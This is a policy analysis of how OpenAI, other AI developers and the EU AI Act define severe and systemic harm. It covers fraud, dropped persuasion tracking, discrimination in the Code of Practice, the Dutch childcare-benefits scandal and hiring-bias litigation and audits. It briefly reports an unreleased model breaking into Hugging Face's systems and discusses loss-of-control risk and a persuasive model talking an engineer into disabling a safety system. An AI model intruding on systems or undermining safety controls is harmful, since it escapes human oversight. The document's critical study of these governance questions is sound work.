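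**Mass fraud** comes closer to meeting OpenAI's criteria than biased hiring does. If 100 million people lost $2,000 each, the total would be $200 billion, and OpenAI's definition does not forbid adding the losses together. It also sets no period for the total, so almost any persistent fraud would eventually reach the threshold. The net-new criterion covers a familiar harm such as fraud if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost. Testing for this harm is harder. A developer can measure how well a model writes a deceptive message, but the losses also depend on banks, phone companies and the victims.

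The last criterion is the main obstacle because it concerns whether the severe harm as a whole is inevitable. Each victim feels the loss at once, but the total becomes severe only over months or years, and in that time banks can block payments, refund customers and warn others. Much of the money may never come back, which makes the harm irremediable for those victims, but it does not make the severe total inevitable.

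OpenAI does not apply this reasoning evenly. It warns that a model with High cyber capability could automate existing cyberattacks and increase their volume, which is also a diffuse harm. The best defence of treating fraud differently is that a single cyberattack on a power grid or hospital network could be disastrous within hours, while no single scam could be. Still, a developer that worries about the volume of ordinary cyberattacks has little reason in principle to ignore that of ordinary fraud.

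**Election disinformation** fails on severity because OpenAI counts injuries, deaths and economic damage, and a manipulated election need not cause any of them. It could cause them indirectly, for example if the winner started a war, but that causal chain is long and hard to test. Election disinformation meets the other criteria reasonably well, since cheap, personalised propaganda may be new in scale and a winner who takes office through deception may be impossible to remove for years. The result depends almost entirely on whether damage to democracy counts as a severe harm in its own right. The Delphi study and the Council of Europe both count it.

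### The removal of persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI had tracked persuasion as one of four categories, along with cybersecurity, weapons and the ability to act autonomously. It graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could supply at almost no cost. A model at the medium level was as persuasive as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. One at the high level was as persuasive as someone able to change a whole country's mind, which OpenAI thought "could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". One at the critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

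The April 2025 version dropped the category without moving it to the list for further study. OpenAI said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards that show where a piece of content came from, and that persuasion risks do not fit the new definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead handle these risks through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools in political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

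As a result, Goldman and Kahn reported, OpenAI would no longer assess models for this risk before releasing them. Monitoring can find an influence campaign only once it has begun. For weapons, by contrast, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before anyone outside the company can use the model.

Several specialists objected. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and those living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the decision was a mistake given that language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, was more concerned that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their systems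 seemed to be approaching it.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to the same reporters, defended the change. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The argument has some merit, since persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But OpenAI tracks capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, which it acknowledges are also dual-use.

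The strongest objection, made by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concerns the old critical level for persuasion. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but argues that OpenAI is still responsible because of the risks at that level. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interest might obtain military secrets or persuade an engineer to disable a safety system. In 2023 OpenAI itself thought such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states. It could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths, and the harm would be new and might be irreversible.

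OpenAI's reason is therefore convincing for a model that writes good opinion pieces but much weaker for one with superhuman persuasive power. The difficulty of measuring persuasion would justify moving it to the second list, where OpenAI puts other abilities that it cannot yet measure well. That list still covers a small part of persuasion, because its entry on long-range autonomy includes successful "social engineering", or tricking people into giving access or information.

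### A second definition for regulators

Since May 2026, OpenAI has worked with two definitions, one in its *Preparedness Framework* and one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The latter explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its definition of systemic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 500 people and did $20 billion of damage would far exceed this threshold but fall well short of the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

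The figures come from SB 53, but OpenAI's summary mistakenly leaves out serious injuries and mentions only fatalities. An incident with 60 serious injuries and no deaths would therefore meet the statutory test but not OpenAI's summary of it. This probably makes no legal difference, because OpenAI also commits to managing catastrophic risks as the act defines them.

The list of risks is also different. Its four categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Harmful manipulation covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to distort public opinion, so this list includes part of what OpenAI removed from its own in 2025. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also includes self-improvement, which is a separate category in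 the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI again lists harmful manipulation, but it sets no capability tiers for it, so a model that was excellent at manipulating voters would not exceed any stated threshold. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. For cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, it estimates severity and probability and sets three capability tiers, though the tiers for loss of control are provisional except where they concern self-improvement.

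The lower casualty figure has not lowered the capability thresholds either. The second and third tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons use almost the same words as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. A model that could help cause 100 deaths but not thousands should matter under the new definition and not under the old one, but in both frameworks the thresholds describe the same abilities. This may be partly because nobody can test a model that precisely. An evaluator can find out whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but not whether the pathogen would kill 60 people or 6,000.

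When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. So the company has kept its higher threshold for its own policy and accepted the lower one where regulators require it.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence had suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but gives no date and no new definition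 of severe harm.

The rewritten framework does not appear to have come out by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report of 17 November for its newest models, still assesses the three tracked categories of 2025. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ratings from it that also use the High and Critical levels. The 2025 definition therefore still seems to be in force. The August announcement is about containing dangerous models, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI plans to lower the threshold or track persuasion again.

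### What other developers count

OpenAI credits Meta, the owner of Facebook, for some of its criteria. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta considers whether an outcome is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's main addition was measurability. Other developers have similar policies but set different thresholds for severe harm. The table describes versions from 2025; companies often revise these documents, so the current wording may differ.

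| Developer and policy | Harm that counts | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2, May 2025) | Large-scale devastation; the 2023 version gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars as examples | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyberattacks under study |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) | Severe harm, with no figure | The same kinds of weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that resist human control |
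| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1, February 2025) | Devastating and possibly irreversible harm on a large scale, with no figure | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Large-scale threats to public safety or national security, with no figure | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |
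| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Malicious use; loss of control |

Anthropic's early examples match OpenAI's definition, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses figures close to California's. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft give no number, which lets them consider harms that are hard to count but makes it difficult for outsiders to show that they have misjudged one. All five policies cover weapons and cyberattacks in some form, but none makes discrimination or ordinary fraud a main category.

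Developers disagree about persuasion. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. A model reaches DeepMind's threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. This weakens the argument that persuasion is too vague for a capability threshold, although writing a threshold is easier than testing whether a model has crossed it.

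Anthropic covers everyday harms in a separate document, *Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms* (2025), which considers physical, psychological, economic, and societal impacts, and impacts on people's autonomy. For each, the company weighs factors such as how likely the harm is, how many people it affects and who they are, how long it lasts, how much the AI contributed, and whether anyone can reduce it. All four harms above, including biased hiring and election disinformation, could count under this approach. It is closer to the Council of Europe's method than to OpenAI's, because a harm does not have to pass every test to count. But it has no severity threshold, and Anthropic decides case by case how much a harm matters and what to do about it.

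## How large-scale discrimination left the EU's list of mandatory risks

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a category that includes threats to fundamental rights. Unlike California's law and OpenAI's policy, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage for these risks. Discrimination violates a fundamental right, so it could in principle count even if it caused no injury or large financial loss. Early drafts of the guidance on the Act required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination, but under the final version signatories must only consider discrimination and may conclude that no full assessment is needed.

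### The Act's definition of systemic risk

The duties cover models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also apply the duties to a model by designating it as having equivalent capabilities or impact.

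A risk is systemic under Article 3(65) if it meets three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and those that use the results.

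The third condition suits diffuse harm, and the definition doesn't require harm to come from a single incident. For example, a bias in one model could pass into hundreds of hiring products, each turning away a few more qualified people from the same group.

Recital 110 of the AI Act includes harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risks. Recitals are the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) traces this recital to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI, and reports that the EU deliberately copied the passage almost entirely. Caroli had worked on the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer.

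### From the first draft to the final Code

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and the others must show this in some other way.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Position of discrimination |
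|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Mandatory |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Mandatory |
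| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | An example of a risk for "potential consideration" |
| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | The same four | Developers must consider it, and must assess it in full if they find it systemic |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) had a one-line entry on discrimination, which covered large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. In its comments on the draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) argued that this was too narrow, because the term "large-scale" could lead developers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, the people whom the right to non-discrimination exists to protect. It also objected to "illegal", because nobody yet knew how anti-discrimination law would apply to these models.

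The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) kept both words and added examples, such as the widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions and products that inherit a model's discriminatory patterns. It left out intentional misuse, so the entry covered a model's own tendencies but not an employer who set out to exclude a group. Signatories had to define an unacceptable level for each risk they identified.

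Later accounts differ on when discrimination became optional. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre think tank, dates the change to the second draft, while Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues date it to the third. The drafts show that it happened in the third, because the second, from December 2024, still required signatories to commit to treating large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The confusion may come from a second list introduced in the December draft, headed "additional risks for consideration", which mentioned harm from biased models.

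The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) moved large-scale discrimination from the mandatory list to an appendix of other risks, alongside threats to privacy, democratic processes and critical infrastructure. Developers still had to select a risk from the appendix for assessment if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, so critics who called these risks optional were overstating slightly. But developers decided for themselves whether a risk met those conditions, and the appendix's heading gave them little reason to examine these risks closely.

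### What the final Code requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the list of four mandatory risks but tightened the duty to look for others. A signatory must now list possible systemic risks from its model. It must draw on five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination. It must also consider information about the model, similar models and past incidents.

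The developer then tests each candidate risk against the Code's "essential characteristics", which repeat the three conditions of Article 3(65). It also considers other features, such as whether the harm grows with the model's capabilities or reach, spreads quickly, or is hard to reverse. A developer might reason that bias in its model could affect millions of applicants through other companies' products, and so meets the conditions on impact and spread, but that older and weaker systems discriminate too. If it concludes that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, it can stop assessing that risk.

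If a developer finds that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must handle it in nearly the same way as the risk of a biological weapon. It must work out scenarios, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The main difference is that developers must use measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities for the four named risks, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

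Before releasing a model, a developer must write a report describing how it identified risks of all five types, so it cannot leave out discrimination without a record. The EU's AI Office can therefore question a weak explanation, but, as Torchio and Goodgeri point out, the developer need not share the full report until the model is released. The Code also requires outside evaluators, but they are less of a check because they test for the systemic risks that the developer has identified.

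The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the final text as an attempt at compromise between the drafters and their critics. The text drops the names of the two tiers, but it still requires four risks to be assessed in every case, and discrimination is not among them. Torchio and Goodgeri therefore overstate the change when they welcome the end of the two-tier system.

### Whether discrimination is specific to advanced capabilities

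The chairs of the drafting groups wrote in a note to the third draft that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws would address them better.

The wording of Article 3(65) gives them a good argument. Every systemic risk must meet the "specific to" condition. The later words about reach describe how a risk can have a significant impact on the market, and they do not remove that condition. Employers were using discriminatory software before general-purpose models existed, so it is hard to argue that only the most advanced models can cause discrimination.

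The Act's lead negotiators rejected this reading in a public letter to the Commission in March 2025. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from CDT Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other organisations, the negotiators regarded systemic risks as inherently significant and saw no need to narrow them further by severity. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues understand the negotiators to mean that a risk can arise simply because a great many people use a model.

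The negotiators' letter, written a year after the negotiations, carries less legal weight than the text, even though they know what they meant to agree. Their position is stronger where the text supports it. The Commission can designate a model because of its impact, and the criteria include how many business customers and end users it has. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which by the company's account fell below the computing threshold but which the Commission could still designate. It would be odd to bring a model under the rules because so many people use it and then let its developer ignore the harms that come from wide use.

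On the narrow reading of "specific", a harm counts only if no weaker technology could cause it. That reading would also exclude cyber offence and manipulation, which are on the list, because people hacked computers and deceived voters long before these models existed. The drafters must have meant something weaker, perhaps that advanced capabilities make the harm considerably worse or more likely. Large-scale discrimination might meet that test.

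CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) offers some evidence that discrimination can grow with a model's capability. It cites research on African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved Africans in the United States. Larger language models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. This undermines the assumption that bias fades as models improve. But the research concerns one kind of prejudice, and a harm that grows with capability is not necessarily specific to highly capable models. The final Code treats that specificity as an essential feature of the risks it covers, and growth with capability as a contributing one.

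Capability could also matter because employers and public authorities are likely to trust a better model with decisions they would not have given to a worse one. Even an unchanged bias would then affect more people, so the harm would depend partly on advanced capabilities.

The chairs' earlier work counts against their decision to remove discrimination from the list. They included it in the second draft's mandatory risks after considering, among other things, whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and whether a developer could meaningfully assess it. The Act's definition did not change between December and March. But these considerations were not strict conditions, so the chairs could have decided that discrimination was a good candidate overall despite not being very specific to those capabilities.

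The recital supports the critics' reading. A recital cannot remove a condition from an article, but if discrimination could almost never be systemic, one of the recital's own examples would have no purpose. The most defensible conclusion is that large-scale discrimination can be a systemic risk when a model's advanced capabilities add to it, but that the Act does not clearly require every developer to find that they do. Only the EU's courts can settle the matter. Until they do, a company that follows the Code has some protection, but under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

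According to the joint letter, the drafters also wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on the safety policies that many companies already had. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop on the Code spoke of reducing the burden on companies so that Europe would not miss out on AI. Familiar procedures make a voluntary code easier to sign, and by September 2025 only one of the largest companies had refused. But the developers' policies cover mainly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a list built on them was likely to omit discrimination whether or not the law required it.

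### The argument that deployers should handle it

Gilbert + Tobin report another reason. A general-purpose model has many uses its developer doesn't know about, so the drafters thought deployers should answer for applications that violate human rights.

Whether a hiring system discriminates depends on the job, the applicants, the instructions to the model and the score below which the employer rejects someone, none of which the developer sees. A model that looks fair in a general test may produce unfair results at one company, and a biased model may do no harm if the employer uses it only to schedule interviews. The deployer can compare outcomes for different groups, change the system and compensate people. With a biological weapon, the user is the attacker, so there may be no responsible deployer to rely on. This is a good reason to put more of the burden on the developer.

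The joint letter counters that risks to fundamental rights arise in the model as well as in the finished product, because they depend on how developers train and adjust the model. CDT adds that deployers often lack the information they need. Under the third draft, developers had to document what they did to detect bias in their training data, but they did not have to share that documentation with the companies that built on their models. Each of those companies might have to look for the same fault without access to the data that caused it.

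Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compares general-purpose models to car engines. She argues that regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of certifying every vehicle built with it. But the EU does approve each type of vehicle as a whole, so the comparison better supports shared responsibility than regulating the model alone. A car maker cannot easily repair a badly designed engine, and a car can be unsafe even if its engine is good.

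In the second draft, the chairs noted that a developer might be able to assess some risks even if it could not reduce them itself. This distinction would have helped, because discrimination often seems to be such a risk. A developer can test its model with matching applications and tell its customers the results, and each customer can then check its own system. Deployers' being better placed to prevent discrimination is therefore a reason to give them duties, but not to excuse developers from testing.

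### High-risk uses and serious incidents

Deployers do have duties under another part of the Act, which classifies systems by what people use them for. It bans a few practices and imposes strict rules on high-risk uses, including hiring and decisions about public benefits. Mistakes in such systems can do great damage, as when Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The rules set no threshold of deaths or dollars and don't require the harm to be systemic, so a hiring tool can be high-risk even if only a few companies use it.

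A company that provides a high-risk system must manage the system's risks to fundamental rights under Article 9 and examine its data for bias under Article 10. Public authorities and some private organisations must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. These duties address discrimination in hiring or benefits more precisely than anything in the Code.

CDT identifies several gaps. A product can contain a model with systemic risk and still fall outside the high-risk category. A general chatbot that gives worse answers to speakers of a minority dialect might also fall outside it. Most private companies do not have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment. CDT also argues that the duty to examine data for bias applies to a general-purpose model's training data only if the same company provides both the model and the high-risk system.

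CDT's objection to Article 9 is less convincing. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information, and CDT concludes that it therefore excludes bias in the underlying model. But a provider can address such bias through design, by choosing a different model, limiting what the model decides or requiring a person to review rejections. The provider does need to know how the available models compare, which again depends on what developers test and disclose.

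The drafters also pointed to the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, but none of these fills the gap. As CDT explains, the Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no such assessment. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide case by case which ones. Equality law forbids employers to discriminate, whatever tools they use, but rejected applicants must find out that they were discriminated against before they can use it.

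Discrimination still comes under one of the Act's requirements for developers. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. CDT points out that serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a developer may have to report illegal discrimination that it was never obliged to test for. The report could affect later models, since signatories must take past incidents into account when they identify systemic risks. But a developer can report only what it learns about, and a biased pattern across thousands of separate rejections is much harder to notice than a cyberattack.

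### Which duties apply in December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models, including assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, have applied since 2 August 2025. Torchio and Goodgeri report that the AI Office gave signatories a one-year grace period for new models, which has now ended. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025.

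The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU lawmakers agreed to one in 2026. The rules will now take effect in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and in August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The duties to manage risks to fundamental rights, examine data for bias and assess the effects before use therefore do not yet bind the companies that sell or use hiring software.

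This weakens the drafters' case, because they moved discrimination off the mandatory list partly because they expected the Act's rules for AI systems to deal with it better. Until those rules take effect, if a developer concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, neither the developer nor an employer using a hiring system built on that model has a duty under the Act to test the system for bias before it is used. The next review of the Code is due by 2027, and Torchio and Goodgeri want the AI Office to use it to add discrimination to the list of systemic risks.

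## Large-scale discrimination: the Dutch benefits scandal and automated hiring

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often after treating them as fraudsters. From 2013 its staff used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and for years a foreign nationality raised an applicant's risk score. The model was far simpler than a frontier model, but the case shows how much damage discrimination can do when a harsh bureaucracy acts on an automated system's output.

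### How the model chose whom to check

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance, based on what parents report, and checks later. If it finds an error, parents owe money they have already spent. The office's director said the model was meant to catch mistakes before the debts grew.

The fullest technical account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Training the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. The total became a risk score between 0 and 1. The model scored all of a month's applications, and staff manually checked the 100 with the highest scores. The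 benefits office instead said that staff in principle checked every application above 0.8 and then those with the highest scores below it.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) calls a system semi-automated if it selects cases but people take part in the decision. The Dutch model fits that description, but the staff who reviewed an application could not see which indicators had raised its score.

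One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high one without other indicators. On the May 2018 scorecard, the indicator's two values were nine points apart. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could confirm its use only from March 2016 to October 2018 because nobody had documented earlier training. The tax authority dropped the indicator because retraining showed that nationality no longer helped predict errors.

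Nationality was legitimately relevant elsewhere in the process, because foreigners can claim the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model recorded only whether someone was Dutch, not whether they were a lawful resident. The data protection authority concluded that less intrusive data would have been enough and that the nationality indicator was discriminatory.

The model treated Dutch citizens with a second passport as Dutch and did not use their dual nationality. Separately, the tax authority kept records of second nationalities that it should have deleted in 2014. Four years later it still held them for 1.4 million Dutch citizens, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports the resulting fine of €2.75 million. The finance ministry was later fined another €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters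 that included some of the parents, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

Officials also used nationality outside the model. In July 2013 one of them requested monthly data on every applicant's nationality to spot sudden rises in claims from particular groups. Staff included nationality in searches after fraud tips, and in two investigations they obtained a list of all applicants of a certain nationality. The data protection authority found this discriminatory too.

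### What officials and the recovery rules added

A high score could delay a payment and usually led to a request for documents. The worst harm came later, from how officials judged those documents and from the law on repayment.

Politicians had pushed the benefits office to fight fraud since 2011. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to find organisers of fraud. The team often investigated childcare agencies, so parents could come under suspicion because of the agency they used. The National Ombudsman called the approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and a government advisory committee later found that the benefits office had deliberately gone beyond the limits of enforcement.

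The recovery rules made small errors very expensive. Until 2019, the tax authority and the courts interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the whole benefit for that year. For example, a parent who received €12,000 but had no receipt for the last €300 of her own contribution would have had to repay the full €12,000. If officials also accused her of intent or gross negligence, she could not get a personal payment plan.

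In its 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the Dutch parliament's inquiry committee blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges, and concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021.

### Families, children and cost

According to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), 69,577 parents had applied for redress by the end of 2025, and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Parents had to repay thousands of euros, and some owed tens of thousands. Each recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400.

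The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. If so, there could be fewer than 24,000 victims. The state secretary called this account incorrect and incomplete in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The tax authority's records show that it sent standard letters but not whether parents answered, so they cannot establish who was wronged. She refused to reassess the parents because that would cause them great distress. There have also been mistakes in the other direction, since 14,805 recognised victims had failed their first assessment.

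More than 2,000 children from affected families were taken into care between 2015 and 2022, and almost 650 of them were still living away from home in June 2022, according to national statistics office figures cited in Dagblad010's *Kinderen toeslagenouders willen onderzoek naar uithuisplaatsing* (2026). The figures do not show how many children would have been removed anyway. Debt can break up a family, but some of these families may have had other serious problems. EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026) reported on 2 December that the children still did not know exactly why they had been removed, although researchers at the University of Groningen had been ready for years to study the reasons. The government plans to apologise in January 2027 and to reassess a limited number of files at first, according to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste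 kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026).

The redress operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to the state secretary's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Just over €1.7 billion of that compensated parents under the two main schemes. The rest covered costs such as debt relief, payments to children and former partners, local support and staff. In March the state secretary expected the total to stay within €11.6 billion. By October the work was expected to continue past the end of 2027, and she estimated that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

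### How much of the harm came from the algorithm

None of these totals measures the harm the model did. The state secretary's letter lists five signs that officials treated a parent with bias, including stopping the benefit without an individual assessment and cutting it over the slightest irregularity. All five are things officials did, so a parent can qualify for compensation whether or not the model flagged her.

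A rough calculation suggests that the model selected only a minority of the victims. If staff checked 100 applications a month, the model sent them about 3,100 during the 31 months for which the nationality indicator is documented. If the practice began in January 2013, the figure is about 6,900. Both figures are far below the 43,753 victims, and some of the selected applications must have contained real errors or come from the same family twice. The estimate could be too low if staff regularly checked more than 100 applications a month with scores above 0.8.

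Even if all 3,100 applications had led to an average award, the compensation would have totalled about €125 million, compared with the €1.7 billion that parents had received. Hoffmann and Frase's test for an AI harm is that it would not have happened without the AI. By that test, some of the families the model flagged probably suffered an AI harm, but those who came under suspicion through an investigation of their childcare agency did not.

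The model's influence may have gone beyond the cases it selected. It was trained on applications labelled incorrect, so if officials had judged foreign parents too harshly, their errors could have become part of its training. Removing the nationality indicator would not have fully corrected this. Amnesty International warns that a seemingly neutral feature such as a postcode can act as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled on 31 individual complaints against the benefits office. It found indirect discrimination in 27, direct discrimination in one, and no discrimination in three. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage.

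The harm is most fairly attributed to both the model, which helped select people for scrutiny in a discriminatory way, and law and administration, which determined the consequences for their families. The repayment rules would have ruined families even without the model, which would mostly have caused delays and extra paperwork if repayments had been proportionate.

### Mobley v. Workday

Hiring software can affect far more people than one country's benefits office, although each decision usually does less harm. The best-known legal challenge is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for Northern California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and that all of them turned him down. One rejection came in the middle of the night,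 less than an hour after he applied.

Mobley claims that the tools reject people disproportionately because of race, age and disability. Under US law, such a claim can succeed without proof that anyone meant to discriminate. Workday denies the claim and says that employers control their own hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when they delegate applicant screening to it. That theory could make a software company liable for discrimination alongside the employers that use its product.

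In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied employment recommendations. Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period, and that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. The group may be much smaller, since one person can send dozens of applications and many applicants are under 40. Lin allowed others to join the case but did not decide whether the software discriminates.

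### What audits of hiring models have found

Establishing in court what a tool does can take years, but researchers can test a language model directly by giving it matching applications. The results depend heavily on the model and the test.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank CVs by how closely they match a job description, using more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11.1%. These figures measure how often a bias appeared, not how large it was, so they do not mean that white applicants had an 85% chance of being preferred.

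For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five widely used chatbot models score about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names and work histories. The models gave women higher scores than similar men, and gave Black men lower scores than similar white men. If an employer hired everyone above a certain score, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

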